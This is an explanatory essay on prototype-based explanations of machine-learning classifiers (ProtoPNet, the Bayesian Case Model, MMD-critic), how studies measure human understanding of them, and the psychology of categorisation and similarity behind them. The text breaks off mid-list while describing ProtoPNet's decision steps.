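# Prototype explanations of classifiers: their basis in the psychology of categorisation and the evidence that people understand them

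## What prototype explanations are and what understanding a model means

A prototype explanation accounts for a computer program's decision by showing typical examples, or parts of examples, that the new case resembles. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. Researchers have tried prototype explanations on photographs, internet memes, tables of data and simulated driving. Advocates expect people to find them easy to understand because people seem to categorise things by resemblance themselves. Experiments can test whether the explanations do help people understand, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter counts as understanding.

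In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ProtoPNet to tell 200 bird species apart. Given a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network named the right species. A display showed a box around the bird's head next to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from a training photograph, with a similarity score of 6.499. A second box marked the wing, next to a typical wing, with a score of 4.392. For each species, the network had weighted such scores and added them to get a total. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains in plain English that another bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one.

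A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. This one learned from training examples, which were photographs labelled with the bird's species. It converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input, rather than matching photographs pixel by pixel. Training adjusts the conversion until birds of the same species tend to get similar lists.

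Similarity is then measured by distance. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three photographs had the embeddings A = (2, 5), B = (3, 5) and C = (9, 1). To find the distance between two photographs, we subtract their numbers pair by pair, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The distance from A to B is 1, and from A to C it is √(49 + 16), or about 8.1, so A is far more similar to B. ProtoPNet uses 128, 256 or 512 numbers for each patch of a photograph, but the principle is the same. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain by example, that people can learn about the data from distances between raw inputs. To learn about the model, they need a measurement that involves the model, for instance one that uses its embeddings.

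### Three senses of "prototype"

The word "prototype can mean an average. The average of the embeddings of all the woodpeckers is the centre of the category, and it may match no actual woodpecker. For example, if males of some species have red crowns and females grey ones, the average crown is a reddish grey that none of them has. Psychologists who favour prototype models of the mind often mean something like this by "prototype". Other psychologists favour exemplar models instead, in which people compare a new thing with many remembered members of the category, typical or not.

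"Prototype" can also mean a real example that is typical of its class, which is the usual sense in machine learning. The clearest name for this is "whole-example prototype", since the prototype is one complete photograph or record from the training data. Poché and colleagues define prototypes as representative instances from the dataset and pair them with criticisms, which are instances the prototypes represent badly. A woodpecker photographed from below in fog might be a criticism.

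The head and the wing in the opening case are prototypes in another sense. Each is a part-prototype, a region of a training image that the network compares with regions of the new image. The network first learns each part-prototype as a list of numbers. The training procedure then replaces that list with the one for the nearest patch in a training image of the same species, so that the part-prototype can be shown as a piece of a real image.

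Writers easily mix these senses. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a case for wider use of prototypes for tabular data, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) describe people as comparing objects with a "mental centroid", then define the centroid as a representative exemplar, although a centroid is an average and an exemplar is a particular member. Evidence that people remember categories as averages would not by itself show that they learn well from one real photograph, let alone from a patch of one.

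Some recent prototypes are generated pictures, like the ones participants saw in the user study for *ProDG* (2026). Poché and colleagues prefer real examples, partly because they are plausible by definition and partly because generating an example means using a second model to explain the first.

### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

A nearest neighbour is the training example closest to the case being classified, so the software has to search for it again for each new case. Prototypes represent a class, and the method fixes them before the new case arrives. An explanation may show only the prototypes that best match the case, but they come from a fixed set that anyone could inspect beforehand.

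A nearest neighbour and a prototype can look identical on a screen, but they differ on unusual cases. The nearest neighbour of a woodpecker hanging upside down in snow may be some other bird upside down in snow, while the woodpecker prototypes still show an upright bird on a trunk. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, makes the same distinction in a table. A similar example must share the features of the case but may have received a different answer from the model, while a typical example need only share the answer.

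Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification*, built two kinds of explanation into one system for flagging hateful and misogynous memes. In one version, an ordinary classifier makes the decision, and a search then retrieves the training memes whose embeddings are most similar to the new meme's. In the other, the system learns prototypes for each class and decides by comparing the new meme with them. The prototype version was less accurate. Its best score for detecting misogyny was 0.648, compared with 0.701 for the ordinary classifier, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

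In that system, the prototypes produce the decision and the neighbours come after it, but these roles can be reversed. A classifier can decide by a vote among the nearest neighbours, and one can choose prototypes for a network that makes its decisions without them.

### Built in or added afterwards

Chen and colleagues stress that their network computes its answer from its prototypes. Removing the woodpecker patches, for example, changes the woodpecker total. The alternative is to look for prototypes that describe a network that has already been trained. Chen and colleagues object that such prototypes play no part in the computation, so explanations made from them are "not always faithful" to the network's decisions. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model used to reach its decision.

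A prototype chosen after training could fail on this count. Suppose a network recognises gulls by the water behind them, and somebody picks out five typical gull photographs that each show the bill clearly. A viewer will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the bill matters to the network, even though every photograph shows a real gull that the network classifies as a gull.

How serious this problem is depends on the method. Poché and colleagues distinguish between prototypes selected from the data alone and those selected using the model's outputs or embeddings. The first kind summarise the dataset, while the second have at least some connection with the model, though the model still does not use them to classify.

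A built-in prototype guarantees that the network made the comparison shown. The score of 6.499 for the woodpecker's head, for example, did go into the total. But the display does not show which property of the head produced the score, so a viewer can be wrong about what the network compared. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two things are both red and round, and a person may think the colour made them match when the model relied on the shape.

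### Five things "understanding" can mean

Unlike faithfulness, which is a property of an explanation, understanding occurs in a person, and it takes more than one form. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is the case. Experiments with explanations use five measures of understanding, most of them closer to enabledness. For each measure, it helps to ask what the experimenter marks the answers against.

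| Measure | What the participant does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | Says what the model will output | A match with the model's output, right or wrong |
| Error detection | Says whether the model's output is correct | Telling right outputs from wrong ones |
| Appropriate reliance | Makes a final decision after seeing the output | Following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong |
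| Learning the category | Classifies new cases without the model | A match with the true category |
| Self-report | Rates the explanation, or their own understanding | No external standard |

Forward prediction is the most direct test of whether somebody understands the model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines it as simulating the model's output "regardless of the true output", which distinguishes it from a test of bird knowledge. The test is easy to run badly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) lists three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and for testing, so participants could pass by remembering the answers. Prototypes add another problem, because a display of woodpecker heads next to the photograph more or less reveals the answer.

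Even a good score leaves some doubt about what the person knows. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would label curves, aided by highlighting rather than prototypes. The AI's label depended on whether the curve had a peak or a valley in one short stretch. Among the 51 people whose highlighting was fully accurate, 23 got at least 16 of 20 predictions right. Asked for the rule, 12 of those 23 stated it correctly, nine described a wrong one and two gave none. Baer and colleagues caution that a pattern in a curve is hard to put into words, so some of the other 11 may have known more than they could express.

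To detect a model's errors and judge when to rely on it, people need to know the subject as well as the model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) proposes that a good mental model of the system leads to appropriate trust and good performance, but these don't always follow. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite an experiment in which people who saw a clear list of the model's feature weights were worse at catching its errors than people who saw only a black box, and another in which explanations led people to accept wrong answers. They cite both experiments as evidence against feature weights. Showing that prototypes do better would require separate evidence.

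Studies of reliance should also count separately how often people accept a model's correct answers and how often they overrule its mistakes. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will make the correct decision 90% of the time without ever overruling a mistake.

Self-report is the easiest measure to collect and the least tied to the others. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, two groups who saw badly misplaced highlighting predicted the AI with 54% and 53% accuracy, close to chance, yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how it worked. With accurate highlighting, prediction accuracy was 69%, and 59% of people said they understood. In part of the *ProDG* study, people rated from 1 to 5 how much a generated prototype looked like the input image. These ratings are informative about the image, but people can give them without any idea of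 how the classifier works.

### One user, several scores

Ana, a hypothetical beginner birdwatcher, uses a network that sorts photographs into red-bellied and hairy woodpeckers. In the training photographs, most of the red-bellied birds were at garden feeders and most of the hairy ones were on tree trunks, and the network learned to rely on the feeder. It classifies 80 of 100 new photographs correctly. Its prototypes are whole training photographs, and Ana notices the feeders in them. She correctly predicts nearly all of the network's answers without seeing them.

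She still cannot tell the two birds apart. When the network's answers appear, she accepts all 100 because she has no idea which 20 are wrong, and without the network she would be guessing. On a questionnaire she would probably give the explanations the highest rating, which they deserve if judged only on forward prediction.

Suppose instead that Ana never noticed the feeders but learned to name the birds from a field guide, so she spots all 20 of the network's errors. When an experimenter asks her to predict the network's labels, she assumes they will be correct and scores 80 out of 100, even though she knows nothing about how the network works. Even when she spots an error, she may confirm the network's label if she assumes the software has information she lacks.

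If a model never errs, a study can't distinguish predicting the model's answer from getting the correct answer. Baer and colleagues designed their simulated AI to always be right, so the two were the same in their study. They propose varying them separately in future work.

### What a no-explanation group adds

Ana's score of 80 out of 100 shows why a study needs a control group. If people who saw prototypes predict a bird classifier's outputs correctly 82% of the time, the prototypes may have contributed almost nothing. A control group does the same task without explanations, so its accuracy shows how well people can predict from what they already know. The benefit of the explanations is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

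*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people. One saw prototype images for a program that drives a simulated racing car. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. The prototype group was better at anticipating the program's failures but did not report more confidence overall, another case in which performance and self-report differed. The groups were small, and they also differed in format, since one saw pictures and the other read text. A third group with randomly chosen pictures would show whether the choice of prototypes mattered.

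Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used a third group of this kind, though not with prototypes. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits, then did ten more cases without help. During practice, one group received useful explanations, one received empty ones that contained no new information, and one received none. People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those given useful ones made smaller errors in the test than those given empty ones (p = 0.0025). Compared with the group given no explanations, people given useful explanations earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036), but their average error was not significantly smaller (p = 0.073). Comparing only the useful and empty explanations would have missed this weaker result. The test measured how well people had learned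 the task, not whether they could predict what the AI would do.

Baer and colleagues had no such group, and they acknowledge this limitation. People with misplaced highlighting did little better than chance, but the experiment cannot determine whether the highlighting simply gave them no useful information or drew their eyes away from the part of the curve that mattered.

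## The argument from human categorisation to prototype explanations

Advocates of prototype explanations usually argue, in a sentence or two, that people think in examples and so will understand a program that explains its decisions with examples. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People categorise things by their similarity to typical cases. Experiments on how people learn categories bear on this, as do studies of everyday categories such as birds and furniture.
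2. People therefore find explanations easier to grasp when they show typical cases. Evidence on this comes from experiments with users, including clinicians.
3. The model's prototypes, and its measure of similarity, resemble the person's own. Technical tests can check part of this, for instance by altering an image and recording how the similarity scores change.
4. So a person who sees the prototypes comes to understand the model. Forward prediction tests this conclusion.

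Even if people categorise by similarity, they may not find it easy to understand a program that does the same, because they do not see how they do it themselves. Most people recognise a chair at once but cannot say what makes it one. Hampton (2006), in *Concepts as Prototypes*, calls this opacity and treats it as one of four signs that a category has a prototype structure.

An advocate can answer that people can understand a model without being able to state how it works. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted a simulated AI well but could not describe its rule. That is a fair answer, but the advocate then has to show that people can predict the model, not just that they find the format natural.

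### What advocates cite

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) opens with the sentence "People like to look at examples." It mentions shoppers who look for another customer like themselves, and patients who prefer blogs about individual cases to guidelines computed from many patients. The program it describes sorts data into clusters and picks one real case as the prototype of each.

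Kim and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experienced fire commanders mostly recognise a fire as a familiar kind and do what usually works for that kind, rather than weighing up options. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Kim and colleagues also draw on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's research on problem solving, and on case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program tackles a new problem by retrieving similar ones it has already solved.

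Klein's commanders decide what to do about a fire by matching it to cases from their years of work. The user of a classifier wants to know how a program reached its answer, and sees somebody else's case, perhaps for the first time. Klein's research is therefore good evidence that experts can decide well by matching, but much weaker evidence that matching will show anyone how a program works. Kim and colleagues cite a finding from case-based reasoning that example cases raise users' confidence in a program's solutions. But this confidence is self-reported, and a program can attach an example to a wrong solution as easily as to a right one. Their own experiment, which used recipes, measured performance instead.

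Karolczak and Stefanowski make a fuller psychological case for prototype explanations, focusing on models that use tabular data, such as records of loan applicants. They start from the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, which they take to show that people classify a thing by comparing it with the centre of a category. Many classifiers instead draw boundaries between categories. Someone who sees only the boundary has to work out from it what the category is like, and Karolczak and Stefanowski call this extra work a "translation tax".

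They also cite the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a stereotype. They point out that doctors rely on "illness scripts", mental pictures of how a disease typically presents. They also use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, effortful System 2 thinking. Reading a list of feature weights requires System 2, because the reader has to weigh the features against each other, whereas recognising a familiar pattern requires only System 1 and leaves the reader more effort for the cases that look wrong.

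Karolczak and Stefanowski's last argument is about memory. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and they get around this limit by chunking, or grouping several items into one. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that this counts against whole-example prototypes for large tables, because people can't take in a row of 500 columns at a glance as they would a photograph. They therefore favour part-prototypes made of a few related columns, but they say nobody has yet built a general method for finding such parts in tables. Existing attempts, including their own network for medical data, have narrow uses or need people to define the concepts by hand.

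### What Rosch claimed

Rosch's experiments in the 1970s established that people agree closely about how typical things are of their categories. For example, they rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin is. People confirm more quickly that a typical member belongs to its category, and children learn the typical members first. Typicality ratings also predict how well a member's name can replace the category's name in a sentence. In a sentence about twenty birds perching on the telephone wires and twittering, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ridiculous.

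None of this shows that people carry a prototype in their heads and compare things with it. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), complained that readers so often misunderstood this point that it needed a discussion of its own, and she gave four warnings:

- To speak of "the prototype" of an everyday category is "a convenient grammatical fiction". The data consist of judgements that some members are more typical than others.
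- Prototypes are not a theory of the steps by which people categorise.
- They are not a theory of how the mind stores categories either.
- Nor are they a theory of learning. People could come to know what is typical by counting features, by storing many examples and matching new ones to them, or by being told.

Rosch also explained that her principles concerned the categories found in a culture and its language, and that she did not intend them as a model of how adults categorise. Rosch and Mervis (1975) had made a similar disclaimer about how people learn categories. According to Hampton, Rosch doubted that prototypes represent concepts in the mind at all. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite her for the claim that people compare objects with a mental centroid, but she declined to draw that theory from her results.

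Advocates of prototype explanations have some excuse for claiming that people categorise by comparison with a prototype. Evans and Green (2006) recount that Rosch proposed this in her early work, where "prototype" meant an abstract summary of a category's main features. But advocates can defend their case better without assuming such a summary. Exemplar models, which have strong support in some laboratory experiments, explain categorisation by similarity without one, and Rosch held that any theory of categorisation must account for how quickly people process typical members. Advocates can therefore rely on the more modest premise that typical cases are the easiest to recognise and learn from. This premise supports using typical woodpeckers to teach people about woodpeckers, but it has no direct bearing on whether the same examples teach people about a network that classifies woodpeckers.

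A typical case also doesn't show how much a category varies. Hampton illustrates this well-known difficulty for prototype theory with a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. The sphere is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary in size and basketballs hardly do, but nobody could infer this from pictures of one typical basketball and one typical watermelon. An explanation with a single prototype for each class also omits this variation. A designer can partly address this by showing several prototypes for each class or adding criticisms.

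### Similar in what respect?

In his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argues that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we specify in what respect. At an airport, for example, a bystander notices the shape, colour and material of the luggage, the pilot cares about its weight, and the passengers care about its destination and owner. Two bags may therefore be alike to the pilot but not to the passengers.

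Counting shared properties does not solve the problem. Suppose the world contains only a woodpecker, a sparrow and a bird feeder, and treat every possible group of these things as a property that its members share. The woodpecker and the sparrow share two properties, since both belong to the group of those two and the group of all three. The woodpecker and the feeder also share two, for the same reason. In a world of n things, any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so no pair is more alike than any other. To conclude that the woodpecker is more like the sparrow, we have to decide which properties matter. Goodman says that this depends on the context and on the interests of whoever is comparing.

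Applied to classifiers, the objection is that "this looks like that" leaves readers to work out in what respect the two things are alike. They may choose a different respect from the one the network learned to use in training.

Experiments confirm that people's judgements of similarity shift with the alternatives they are offered. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, describe a study by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people chose the country most similar to Austria. Offered Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland had made people think of political systems, and Norway made them think of geography. The prototypes in a display could likewise affect which features a viewer notices. Shown a woodpecker prototype, the viewer might notice its bill if the alternative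 is a sparrow and its crown if the alternative is another woodpecker.

Expertise also changes the respects in which people judge things to be similar. Medin and colleagues cite research in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features and experts sorted them by the underlying principle. A radiologist and a patient might likewise agree that two scans match but disagree about why.

Medin and colleagues still see a use for similarity. They argue that comparing two things determines the respects in which they count as similar, because people line up the parts of both and check whether a feature of one also appears in the other. In an example they borrow, several aunts look at a newborn baby, and each sees the features of a different ancestor. What each aunt sees depends on the face she has in mind, but it is not arbitrary. *The role of similarity in categorization* reaches a similarly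 moderate conclusion, that similarity is constrained enough to explain many categories at least in part.

This is a good defence of the premise that people categorise by similarity, but it doesn't narrow the gap between person and model. A person can be systematic in choosing the respects in which to compare things, and those respects can still differ from the ones the network uses.

The advocates' best reply is to specify the respect in which a case resembles its prototype. Kim and colleagues observe that somebody who shares our taste in horror films can help us find good ones, even if we disagree about cartoons. Their program therefore marks the features that matter in each prototype. In an illustration with cartoon faces, it shows a green, square face and indicates that colour and shape define the cluster, while the eyes and mouth do not. Karolczak and Stefanowski take a similar approach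 to tabular data. Their example of a part-prototype for "luxury property" covers homes of at least 250 square metres, no more than 2 kilometres from the centre, built in 2020 or later.

The reply succeeds, but it has a drawback that Goodman pointed out. Once we have named the shared property, we can drop the word "similar" without losing anything. A reader who knows the three conditions for a luxury property can apply them as a rule, without comparing the home with any other. The explanation may be very clear, but we can no longer use the research on how people judge resemblance to explain why. Kim and colleagues can at least say that their reader still gets a complete, real example, which shows how the important features go together. For photographs, even naming the shared property is difficult, because a box around a bird's head marks only a location.

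### When a convincing match misleads

Kahneman and Tversky studied the representativeness heuristic chiefly because it leads people into error. People who judge by resemblance tend to neglect how common the category is. Suppose 1 in 100 woodpeckers at a site belongs to a rare species, and 90% of the rare birds and 10% of the common ones look like the rare species' prototype. Among 1,000 woodpeckers, 9 rare birds and 99 common ones match the prototype, so a bird that matches has only about an 8% chance of being rare.

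A display that shows the bird next to the rare prototype reveals the likeness but omits the 8%. If the classifier has wrongly labelled the bird "rare", the display makes the mistake look reasonable. Prototypes are attractive because they fit human intuition, but that fit could also make them persuasive when the model is wrong.

Karolczak and Stefanowski reply that people who aren't shown a prototype will use the one in their heads, which may be badly biased, and that a real case from the data at least corrects that bias. This is true of a mistaken stereotype, but a real case doesn't stop people from neglecting frequencies, which a designer would have to print next to the picture.

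Karolczak and Stefanowski's second answer is the mismatch signal. They argue that when the model's prototype clashes with the reader's own idea of the category, the clash interrupts intuitive acceptance and makes the reader think. They compare this with cognitive forcing functions, which are changes to how a person works with an AI that make them stop and reason, such as having them decide before seeing its answer. In an earlier experiment they cite, cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on an AI.

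The comparison is imperfect because having to decide first slows people down on every case, whereas a prototype does so only when it looks wrong. Looking wrong is also an unreliable sign that the label is wrong. The rare woodpecker looks right, so the reader gets no warning even though the label is probably false. A penguin correctly classified as a bird may raise a false alarm because it looks so little like a typical bird. A beginner who doesn't know what a woodpecker looks like has no mental image to compare with the prototype.

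The signal should be most useful to an expert when the model relies on something odd. Karolczak and Stefanowski give the example of a model that predicts financial risk by combining an applicant's ID number with the time of day, which anyone who works in lending would question. They acknowledge that the claimed cognitive benefits are still "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings", and call for experiments that measure whether explanations make people more careful when the model is wrong.

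### The rival account: people project their own beliefs

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) start instead from our tendency to assume that other people's beliefs resemble ours when we know little about them. They propose that we treat an AI in the same way, first expecting it to give the answer we would give ourselves. When we see an explanation, we compare it with the one we would have given for each possible answer, and shift our expectation towards the answer whose explanation matches best.

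They express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For an image x, an explanation e and a possible answer c,

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp(−λ(1 − s)).

The first term is the person's belief about the AI's answer before seeing the explanation. In the second term, s is the similarity between the AI's explanation and the one the person would have given for c, where 1 is a perfect match. The number λ sets how quickly support for an answer falls as the match gets worse.

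Suppose an image contains both a toaster and a quill, and a person thinks it 70% likely that the AI answered "toaster" and 30% likely that it answered "quill". They then see a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions that most influenced the AI. The highlighted area has a similarity of 0.2 to the area they would have marked for the toaster and 0.8 to the one for the quill. With λ at 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by e³, or about 20, which raises the person's belief in "quill" from 30% to about 90%.

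Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which an image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. In a forward-prediction task, participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label, and these marks served as the human explanations in the comparison.

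Without maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, although the AI was right about only a third of the photographs. The maps improved predictions by 14 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered them by about 3 points where it was right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the AI less well with the map than without it. The theory's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86, where 1 is perfect). Some of that agreement is expected, because the formula's starting beliefs come from the answers of the group without maps. The stronger evidence is that the full formula predicted answers significantly better than those starting beliefs alone (p = 0.006).

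The 73% does not prove that people were projecting. They might instead believe that AI systems are good at recognising objects, which would lead to the same answer on photographs that people find easy. Photographs that people tend to get wrong would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues regard their theory as general, but they tested it on saliency maps, so it may not apply to prototypes. If it does, it changes the argument considerably. The network in the earlier example recognises gulls by the water behind them, but its prototypes each show a clear view of the bill. Viewers would have picked much the same photographs themselves, so they would conclude that the network recognises gulls the way they do, and expect it to recognise one in a car park. The premise that the model's similarity resembles the person's is false here, but viewers would have assumed it before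 seeing any prototypes, and the prototypes would only make them surer of it.

An advocate can reply that projection and similarity are compatible. In Yang and colleagues' theory, people revise their beliefs by judging how similar two explanations are, and a prototype can prompt that revision as well as a saliency map can. The garden feeders in Ana's prototypes are an example, since few people would choose a feeder to represent a woodpecker. On this view, designers should include the prototypes that people would not have chosen, even though those come least naturally.

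## How prototypes are computed and used in a decision

An algorithm, rather than a designer, usually picks the prototypes, and its objective determines which examples people see. The Bayesian Case Model picks one typical case for each cluster of similar cases. MMD-critic picks a set of cases that matches the whole dataset as closely as possible, and ProtoPNet learns patches of photographs that help it classify images correctly. The methods also differ in how directly their prototypes affect the decision.

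### The Bayesian Case Model

Kim and colleagues start from an imagined process that produces data. Each cluster has a prototype, and a new case copies the prototype's important features and gets the rest at random. The program then works backwards, from the real data to the prototypes and features that would best account for them. The process needs five symbols:

- xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in case i, such as the colour of the twelfth face.
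- pₛ is the prototype of cluster s, which is always a real case. Its value for feature j is pₛⱼ.
- ωₛ is a list of 0s and 1s, with one entry per feature. ωₛⱼ is 1 if feature j matters to cluster s.
- φₛⱼ is the list of probabilities of each possible value of feature j in cluster s.
- πᵢ is the list of proportions in which case i draws on the different clusters.

A function g makes new cases copy the prototype. For each possible value v of feature j,

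g(v) = λ(1 + c) if ωₛⱼ = 1 and v = pₛⱼ,
g(v) = λ otherwise.

The researchers choose the positive numbers λ and c. The process then draws φₛⱼ, a list of probabilities, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such lists. On average, each value's probability equals its g divided by the sum of g over all values.

In the earlier example with the green, square cartoon face, colour and shape have a 1, λ is 1 and c is 50. If faces come in three colours, g is 51 for green and 1 for each of the other two, so a new face in this cluster is green with an average probability of 51/53, or 96%. If there are also three face shapes, about 93% of new faces will be both green and square. The mouth has a 0, so g is 1 for every kind of mouth, and the prototype's mouth is no more likely than any other. Raising c makes new faces more likely to share the prototype's colour and shape, and setting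 it to 0 would remove the prototype's influence.

A case can also take different features from different clusters. For example, Kim and colleagues imagine a film-watching profile that takes its horror films from one typical viewer and its action films from another.

To work backwards, the program uses Gibbs sampling. It starts with random guesses about the clusters, prototypes and important features, then repeatedly redraws one guess at a time, given the current values of the others. A feature is more likely to be marked as important if the members of the cluster agree on it. On handwritten digits, the program at first marked pixels near the border, which are blank in almost every digit, but later marked pixels that set the digits apart. For a 7, these included the blank area on the left, where a 9 would have its loop. A reader who saw only the picture of the 7 would probably look at the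 ink, so the marks add information to the prototype.

The program forms the clusters without labels, so they are not classes. To classify a case, Kim and colleagues pass its proportions πᵢ to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between classes. With 70 training examples of each digit, this combination was right 77% of the time. The prototypes affect the proportions that the classifier receives, but the classifier learns separately how to use those proportions. Somebody who sees the prototypes can therefore understand what the clusters are like without knowing how much each one counted towards the label.

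### MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey how complex a dataset is. Their method, MMD-critic, first selects prototypes and then criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent badly.

It needs a measure of similarity between two cases, called a kernel. A common choice is

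k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between a and b, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity close to 0.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far one collection of cases differs from another. Let X be the full dataset of n cases x₁ to xₙ, and let S be a set of m cases chosen from it as prototypes. Then

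MMD²(X, S) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σₚ k(xᵢ, p) + (1/m²) Σₚ Σ_q k(p, q),

where i and j run over the whole dataset, and p and q run over the prototypes. In words, this is the average similarity within the data, minus twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. If the prototypes reflect the data perfectly, it is 0.

The average similarity within the data is the same whichever prototypes we choose. Minimising MMD² therefore means maximising a simpler score:

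J(S) = 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes) − (average similarity among prototypes).

This score rises when the prototypes resemble many cases and falls when they resemble each other. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search, repeatedly adding the case that gives the highest score until it has enough prototypes.

Suppose we have 20 photographs of woodpeckers: nine on tree trunks, nine on the ground and two in flight. For simplicity, two photographs have a similarity of 1 if they show the same pose and 0 otherwise. The table gives the score J after each possible addition.

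| Prototypes so far | Add a trunk photograph | Add a ground photograph | Add a flight photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 trunk | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1 trunk, 1 ground | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2 trunk, 1 ground | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2 trunk, 2 ground | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The method picks a trunk photograph, a ground photograph, and then another of each, and adds a bird in flight only as the fifth prototype. Every prototype counts equally, so as one of three, a flying bird would stand for a third of the dataset, although only a tenth of the photographs show one. A second trunk photograph misrepresents the dataset slightly less. Prototypes can therefore hide minorities even when the method works as intended, and somebody who sees four or fewer here will not know that the dataset contains flying birds.

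To find what the prototypes miss, MMD-critic uses the witness function:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σₚ k(x, p).

The function f is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. With one trunk prototype and one ground prototype, f is 9/20 − 1/2 = −0.05 for every bird on a trunk or on the ground. For a flying bird, f is 2/20 − 0 = 0.10. The method chooses as criticisms the cases where f is furthest from zero in either direction, so it picks a flying bird.

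Criticisms are chosen by the size of f, regardless of its sign, so a criticism need not be unusual. If the only prototype is a photograph of a bird on a trunk, f is 0.10 for a flying bird, 0.45 for a bird on the ground and −0.55 for another bird on a trunk. The best criticism would therefore be a second trunk photograph, because the single prototype makes trunks look too common. Criticisms become a good guide to minorities only once there are enough prototypes to cover the majority.

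The method also adds a term, log det K, that favours varied criticisms. K is the table of similarities among the criticisms, and its determinant shrinks as they become more alike. For two criticisms with similarity r, the determinant is 1 − r², so the term is 0 when r is 0 and about −1.7 when r is 0.9. Our two flying birds have a similarity of 1, so the method would never choose both.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran MMD-critic on photographs of dog breeds, which an existing network had converted into embeddings of 2,048 numbers. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

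Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if each new prototype improves the score and later ones improve it by less and less. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides on the paper, reproduces demanding conditions that are enough to ensure this pattern. One of them limits the similarity between any two different cases to 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a case's similarity to itself, which is about a billionth for 1,000 cases. In such a dataset, no case would resemble another closely enough to represent it. The woodpecker example breaks these conditions, since adding a third prototype lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.34. Greedy search may still work well on real data, but this guarantee doesn't explain why it would.

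*Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) proves bounds under a looser version of diminishing returns and introduces ProtoDash, a faster algorithm that also weights the prototypes. In the woodpecker example, one photograph of each pose, weighted 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, would match the dataset perfectly.

MMD-critic doesn't classify anything by itself. To test its prototypes, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo gave each new case the label of the most similar prototype. In that classifier, the prototypes determine the label and the criticisms have no effect on it.

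### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

ProtoPNet builds the comparison into the classifier. Chen and colleagues gave it ten part-prototypes for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 in all. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches. Each patch z has its own embedding.
2. For each prototype pⱼ, the network computes the squared distance to every patch, d² = ‖z − pⱼ‖², and keeps the smallest.
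3. It converts that distance into a similarity score, sⱼ = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a patch matches perfectly.
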